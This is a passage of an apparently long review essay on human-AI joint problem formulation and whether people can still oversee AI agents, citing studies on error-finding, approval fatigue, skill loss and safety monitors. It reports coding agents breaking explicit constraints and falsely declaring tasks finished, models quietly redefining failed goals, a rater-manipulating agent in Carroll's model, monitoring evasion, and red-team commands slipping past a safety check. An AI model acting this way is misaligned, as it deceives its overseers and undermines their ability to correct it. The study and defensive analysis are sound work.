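|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Cybernetic Teammate* | Yes | No | Yes | Experts who didn't know the group |
| Luan and colleagues | No, only human pairs | Yes | No | Trained judges |
| Shi and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Nobody rated the designs |
| Quan and colleagues | No | No | Yes | The participants |

No row has all three comparisons that a test of synergy needs. These studies show that AI can improve people's ideas, and that some ways of working lead people and AI systems to build more on each other's proposals. None establishes that a person and an AI system who do this outperform the AI system alone.

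### When the experimenter sets the question

All this evidence is also of limited use for understanding how people and AI formulate problems together, because the experimenters had nearly always formulated the problem already. About 85% of the comparisons in the 2024 analysis came from tasks in which people chose among set options, and the person usually made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. The average loss of 0.23 standard deviations is therefore fairly good evidence about taking advice on a problem already set, but poor evidence about joint problem solving.

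The tests of idea generation gave participants more freedom, but the company still chose the business need, and the researchers chose the water shortage and the toaster. A designer could decide that her toaster should be portable, but she couldn't redefine the problem, as one of the designers of the train's litter system did by deciding that the real problem was the toilets.

A practical reason for this is that a researcher measuring synergy has to score the person, the AI and the pair on the same scale, which is simplest when all three answer the same question. Suppose the radiologist and the system notice that a third of the 100 X-rays come from a ward that orders one after every fall, and they propose a rule for when an X-ray is needed. The rule might help the hospital more than reading a few more X-rays correctly, but it wouldn't change their score. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that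 the 2024 analysis also had to leave out tasks that neither partner could do alone, though a partner might matter most on such tasks. Fixed standards also limit Kim and colleagues' finding of no link between the number of requirements and quality.

### An experiment on joint formulation

A better test would vary only who formulates the problem. Suppose researchers build a simulated clinic and recruit real clinic managers to run it. Everyone starts with the same request, to reduce missed appointments. Some of the relevant facts are in the appointment records. Others, such as the busy phone line, are known only to the receptionists, played by actors who answer when asked. Still others, such as that some patients share a phone, come only from experience running a clinic.

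The researchers then assign the job of writing a brief, which states what to achieve, under which constraints and how to measure success, to one of four groups:

- **Manager alone.** She reads the records, talks to the receptionists and writes the brief without AI.
- **AI alone.** An agent does the same, and can send the receptionists questions.
- **Advice.** The agent gives the manager a finished brief, which she can accept or replace with her own.
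- **Joint formulation.** The manager and the agent write the brief together, and either can question or change any part of it.

The same AI agent then carries out every brief without talking to anyone, so any difference in results comes from the brief. After three simulated months, each group sees what happened and can rewrite its brief. This gives people feedback that most experiments have lacked and lets them change the goal based on later findings.

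Scoring is the hardest part. Counting missed appointments would penalize any group that found a better objective. The researchers could instead record several outcomes over a simulated year, such as the number of patients seen, how long they waited and how much overtime the staff worked. Before the experiment, separate panels of patients, receptionists and managers would say how much each outcome matters to them. The researchers would then report a separate score for each panel. Rittel and Webber's objection that people judge by different values would still apply, but the results would show where those values led to different scores. If the joint briefs scored highest with the managers' panel and lowest with the patients', the pair would have worked out a better plan for the managers.

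A week later, each manager would also read briefs from all four groups, without knowing who wrote them, and choose one for her own clinic. If she doesn't choose her own brief, she may have agreed to it only because the agent was persuasive at the time.

The joint group would show synergy in formulation if its briefs did better than those of both the managers alone and the AI alone. If it also did better than the advice group, the back-and-forth would have added something. If it only matched the advice group, managers could save time by reading a proposal and deciding. And if the AI alone did as well as the joint group, the reason to involve managers in formulating the problem would have to be something other than the quality of the brief, such as their responsibility for the clinic.

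Such an experiment would be expensive. Each group would need about 115 people for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.37 standard deviations between two groups, the gain from AI at Procter & Gamble. The three groups that include clinic managers would therefore need 345 of them. When a better model came out, the researchers could rerun the AI-alone group overnight and reuse the results of the managers who had worked without AI, but they would need 230 new managers to repeat the other two groups.

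## Whether the person can still check the work

Even if an AI system could formulate a problem as well alone as with a person, there would still be a reason to involve a person, because somebody should be able to catch the system's mistakes. *Oversight* is a person's ability to understand, check, correct and stop what an AI system does. Dutta and colleagues think that close cooperation provides much of this by itself. They argue that when an agent takes a request and returns with a finished solution, the person can't influence the decisions it makes alone or revisit early ones that turn out to rest on wrong assumptions. If she helps build the solution step by step, she can do both, and she also learns how it works and why each part is there.

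Suppose the clinic's program offers every cancelled slot to the next person on the waiting list, regardless of appointment length. A patient who needs 40 minutes then gets a 10-minute slot. A manager who received the finished program might first learn of this when a physician complains. If she had gone through the rules with the agent, she might have asked about appointment length before anyone wrote the code.

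The argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. A person who takes part in each step understands the result and the reasons for its parts.
2. A person who understands the result notices its mistakes.
3. A person who notices a mistake corrects it before it does harm.
4. The standard she checks the work against is still her own.
5. Joint work is therefore a form of oversight.

Dutta and colleagues argue for roughly the first three. They don't state the fourth, but they recognize that it can fail when an agent helps set the goal, and they regard this as a considerable risk of their framework.

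### Understanding the result

People can take part in work while doing little of the thinking. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of tasks they had used it for. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in their own ability reported more. Many described a shift from doing the task to overseeing it, which meant checking facts and fitting the output to their needs. The survey relies on self-reports and can't show whether trust in the AI reduced people's thinking or whether they trusted it most where little thought seemed necessary.

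*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports that the 52 participants, mostly junior engineers, completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz to test their understanding. Those with the assistant scored 17% lower and didn't finish significantly faster. Within that group, engineers who asked the assistant about concepts scored 65% or higher, and those who had it write the code scored below 40%.

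In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel (2026) had 35 people work with code they had written themselves and code they had generated by prompting an LLM. They solved comprehension tasks 20% faster on the code they had written and found 11% more of the faults planted in it. People who relied heavily on the chat and engaged little with the task had significantly lower comprehension.

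In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people built websites and then answered questions about their own code. Among those using coding agents, novices submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well. When all participants had to extend their code without an agent, those who had used one did about as well as the others, because the better code their agents had written made up for their weaker understanding of it. People understood more when the agent wrote simpler code, so designers can improve understanding without giving people more work.

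In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), some developers used AI only to confirm what they had already worked out from the code. More often, developers asked it for an overview and read the code alongside it. Others read the AI's explanation instead of the code, and one of them reported having "missed a lot of vital information" as a result.

So the evidence supports the premise that people tend to understand the parts of the work they have thought about, which is narrower than the premise Dutta and colleagues need. A manager who answers "looks good" to twelve proposals has taken part in twelve steps but may not be able to explain any of them. Even the narrower premise rests mostly on comparisons between people who chose how to use the AI, and the engineers who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or more able.

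### Finding the mistakes

The most direct test of whether an AI partner helps people find mistakes comes from social science. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, most with three members. Each team received a published study in economics, political science or psychology, with its data and code. The teams had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for errors in the code or data, and propose two robustness checks (extra analyses that test whether a finding holds up).

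Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much as they liked. AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and were not supposed to read the article, the code or the data themselves. They uploaded the files, asked for instructions and ran the code ChatGPT gave them. The events took place between February and November 2024, so the models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
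|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes needed, if successful | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors as AI-assisted teams, a statistically significant difference. Major errors are those that could affect the study's claims, such as a wrongly defined variable, and finding them is the task that matters most for oversight. The two groups did not differ significantly on the other measures, so AI assistance gave the teams no measurable advantage.

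Brodeur and colleagues later held focus groups with 25 of the participants. AI-assisted researchers said they had handed over small jobs, such as finding files and writing routine code, while keeping control of the concepts. That is close to the division of labor Licklider wanted, yet they found fewer of the serious errors. One possible reason is that a researcher who searches through the files herself comes across things she wasn't looking for, as the physician might when he copies results out of his 40 papers. Brodeur and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that people may try harder when nobody else can take the blame.

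Human-only teams weren't good at finding errors either, since the teams as a whole missed about 85% of the errors the organizers already knew about. The experiment covered only 12 studies. Participants became coauthors of the paper however well they did, so some may not have tried very hard. AI-assisted teams that sent more prompts found more errors than those that sent fewer, but the groups were too small to tell whether this was chance.

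The 37% comes from people who relayed files to a chatbot under a rule against reading them, and Brodeur and colleagues call it a lower bound on what an autonomous system could do. Current agents run and correct code on their own, so they would very probably reproduce more. The result about major errors may hold for longer, because it concerns what people notice when they have help. But the teams were checking strangers' work. People who had written an analysis with an AI system would know it better, and might also be more attached to it.

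### Stepping in on time

A person who notices a mistake also has to act on it in time. With a coding agent, she can approve each action beforehand, interrupt the agent as it works, or correct it afterwards. Logs show how people divide their attention among these three options.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, up to early 2026. Newer users let it act without any approval in about 20% of their sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn runs from a user's message until the agent stops. Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to watching for trouble. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction.

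*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share them. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected to its work after it had finished in about 46%. The delay before they could object was usually short, since the median turn lasted about 20 seconds, but the longest turns lasted almost an hour.

In the open-source data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic, however, had found that Claude Code paused to ask more often than people interrupted. The two datasets cover different users and periods, and may not count questions in the same way. If the open-source figures are typical, people usually have to notice for themselves when an agent needs guidance.

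Baumann and colleagues also found some evidence that joint work is safer. They ran an automated security scanner on the code that developers kept. Code written almost entirely by the agent introduced 0.47 flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when person and agent both wrote some of it and 0.12 when the person wrote it all. Nobody assigned developers to these ways of working, though, and people may have let the agent write everything on projects where they cared less about security.

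*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* analyzes 16,118 breakdowns found in logs, but counts only those that a developer complained about, so it leaves out any that developers missed. In 38% the agent had violated an explicit constraint, and in 23% it had misreported its own work, for example by declaring a task finished when it wasn't. Breakdowns became less common over time, but these two kinds made up a growing share. False reports are especially bad for oversight, since a busy supervisor often reads the report and not the code.

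Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how often people catch a dangerous command when they review an agent's work. In the test, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved the agent's commands one at a time. During each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, with a rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check that runs separately from the agent blocked 89% of the same commands.

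The testers stopped only 6 commands that the automated check let through, while the check stopped 800 that the testers approved. If either could block a command, together they would catch 943 of the 1,053, less than one percentage point better than the check alone.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with the automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. The developer Simon Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely, but notes that the automated check still misses 11% of the dangerous commands.

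Approving every command involved people in each step but provided almost no oversight. According to the same announcement, Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The gap suggests that people exercise more judgment over what an agent will do than over how it does it, although plans may also be wrong more often than commands. If people do judge plans more carefully, their effort is better spent on the formulation and the plan than spread evenly over every step.

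People also need to see what happens between the plan and the result. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports interviews with 12 developers who had used coding agents for over a year. They said logs showed isolated symptoms, such as a failed command, but not how the failure followed from an earlier decision. To correct an agent, they had to work out the cause themselves.

### Keeping the skill to supervise

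In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. As Lee and colleagues summarize it, a machine that handles the routine cases and leaves the exceptions to a person takes away the practice that person needs to handle them. Her argument predates generative AI, but experiments can now test it on ordinary thinking.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems and let a randomly chosen group use an assistant built on GPT-5 that had the answers. After 11 problems, they removed the assistant without warning. In the main version, with 585 people, the assisted group then solved 71% of three further problems, while the others solved 77%. The gap is small, but it appeared after a session of about 15 minutes.

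How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had one. Those who said they mostly took answers from it solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the assistant. People chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between the groups could explain the result, although the groups had done about equally well before the main part of the experiment.

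In a randomized trial, Bastani and colleagues gave about a thousand high-school students either ordinary GPT-4, a version that offered hints instead of solutions, or no AI. Compared with students who had no AI, those with ordinary GPT-4 did 48% better in practice and 17% worse in a later exam without it. Those with the hints did 127% better in practice, and the researchers detected no loss in the exam. Fan (2026), who describes the trial in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, concludes that the effects of AI on unaided skill range from clearly negative to clearly positive, apparently depending on who does the thinking, and that no study yet shows what is happening to the population as a whole.

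These participants were learning, whereas supervisors are often experts already. There is an early sign that experts' skill can fade too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who examine the colon for growths that can become cancerous. The doctors found such growths in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their centers introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they performed without AI in the three months after. The study compared two periods without randomizing, so differences in patients or season may have contributed to the drop.

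Joint work could partly address Bainbridge's concern about people losing skills, because the person keeps practicing the parts of the work she still does. A clinic manager who settles the rules for cancelled slots with her agent stays good at judging what the clinic needs, and would probably catch a rule that sends long appointments to short slots. But she gets no practice at reading code, so if the agent makes a mistake implementing a good rule, she depends on tests, other people, or another machine to catch it.

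### When the standard shifts

In the cases so far, the person had a standard for judging the work but had difficulty applying it. When the person and the agent formulate the problem together, the agent also helps set that standard, so the person may approve a result because the agent has changed what she approves of. The travel planners who used CoTrace had overlooked decisions their chatbot made, even though they were only planning a day out.

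Carroll and colleagues study the incentive behind this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, what the person wants can change from one step to the next, and the machine's actions can cause the change. Suppose the clinic manager rates her agent out of 10 every week, and the agent learns to earn high ratings. If it works hard at filling slots, she gives it 6. But it could spend the first week persuading her that the number of messages sent is a better measure of service. She finds this irritating and gives it 2. After that she counts messages, which are easy to send, and gives it 9 every week. By her original standard, those later weeks deserve a 3, because many slots stay empty.

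| Standard used to score ten weeks | Agent fills slots | Agent persuades her |
|---|---|---|
| Her view in each week | 60 | 83 |
| Her view at the end | 60 | 90 |
| Her view at the start | 60 | 29 |

An agent that maximizes her weekly ratings scores higher by persuading her once it plans three weeks ahead (20 points against 18). Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if the average rating is higher once the person has changed, influencing her always produces a higher total rating over a long enough period. They argue that systems trained on people's immediate reactions, such as some that recommend videos, come closest to the first row of the table. Standard training on human comparisons of finished answers is closer to the second.

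The manager started out wanting fewer missed appointments. An agent bound to that view would have had a reason to resist her switch to reducing unfilled slots, which was a better goal. Looking only one week ahead would remove the incentive to influence her in this example, but not in general, because some influence brings immediate gains. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks today but reduces trust later.

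Carroll and colleagues also consider allowing influence only when every version of the person would prefer the outcome to having no AI system. This rules out the agent that promotes message counts. In several of their examples, however, only doing nothing meets this condition.

The numbers alone aren't enough to determine which changes are acceptable. The same table would fit an agent that spends an irritating week convincing a manager to stop counting messages and start asking patients what they need. She later endorses the change, though she would have scored it badly beforehand. Carroll and colleagues make the same observation about their own examples, where the same mathematics can describe manipulation or education depending on the story attached to it. Their mathematical analysis shows that common training methods can reward such influence, but it doesn't measure how often real assistants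 exert it.

### Safeguards and what has been tested

Dutta and colleagues propose three protections:

- The agent must clearly communicate any change to the objective. Developers could write such rules down, generate examples that follow them, and train the agent on those examples.
- If the person's preferences conflict with the agent's, the person's prevail.
- A second agent, which the first can't manipulate, monitors the work and alerts the person to changes in the objective that nobody clearly communicated.

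These would help against an agent that quietly changes the goal. Dutta and colleagues cite a report of language models that failed at a goal and then redefined it to make it easier. At the clinic, an agent that couldn't fill enough slots might start counting slots as filled once it had offered them to someone. A monitor that compares the agreed objective with what the program counts could catch this.

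These safeguards would do little against the agent that promotes message counts. It argues its case openly, so it has communicated the change. The manager agrees, so there is no conflict in which her preference could prevail. The monitor has no undeclared change to report.

Dutta and colleagues offer these safeguards as proposals, and the evidence on each is indirect. The closest thing to a test of declared changes is in *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that keeps a versioned record linking people's intentions to the code and the evidence that it works. Ten people who used the system on their own projects reported understanding an agent's changes faster and more clearly. The researchers describe the study as small and exploratory, and it relied on the participants' impressions.

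The rule that the person's preference prevails works only if the agent follows it. The most common breakdown in the coding logs was an agent violating an explicit constraint, so developers can't assume that stating the rule is enough.

The best evidence is for separate monitors, though it concerns a different job, spotting dangerous commands. Anthropic's automated check did this far better than its testers. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked the check with commands designed to slip past it, the check missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research lab Transluce that found severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9% of the sessions in their dataset. A monitor that the working agent can't manipulate is therefore still a goal.

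Monitoring a goal is also harder than monitoring commands. A check can detect a command that deletes a database with little information about the project. But it can't detect that "filled slots" has come to mean "offered slots" without a record of what the partners agreed, and most chatbots don't keep one.

When an agent openly persuades someone, the check has to come from outside the conversation. The clinic could keep the manager's original request next to the current objective. A week later, a colleague who hadn't talked to the agent could ask her what had changed her mind. If she answered that patients had been unable to get through by phone, the colleague could call the clinic to check whether that was true.
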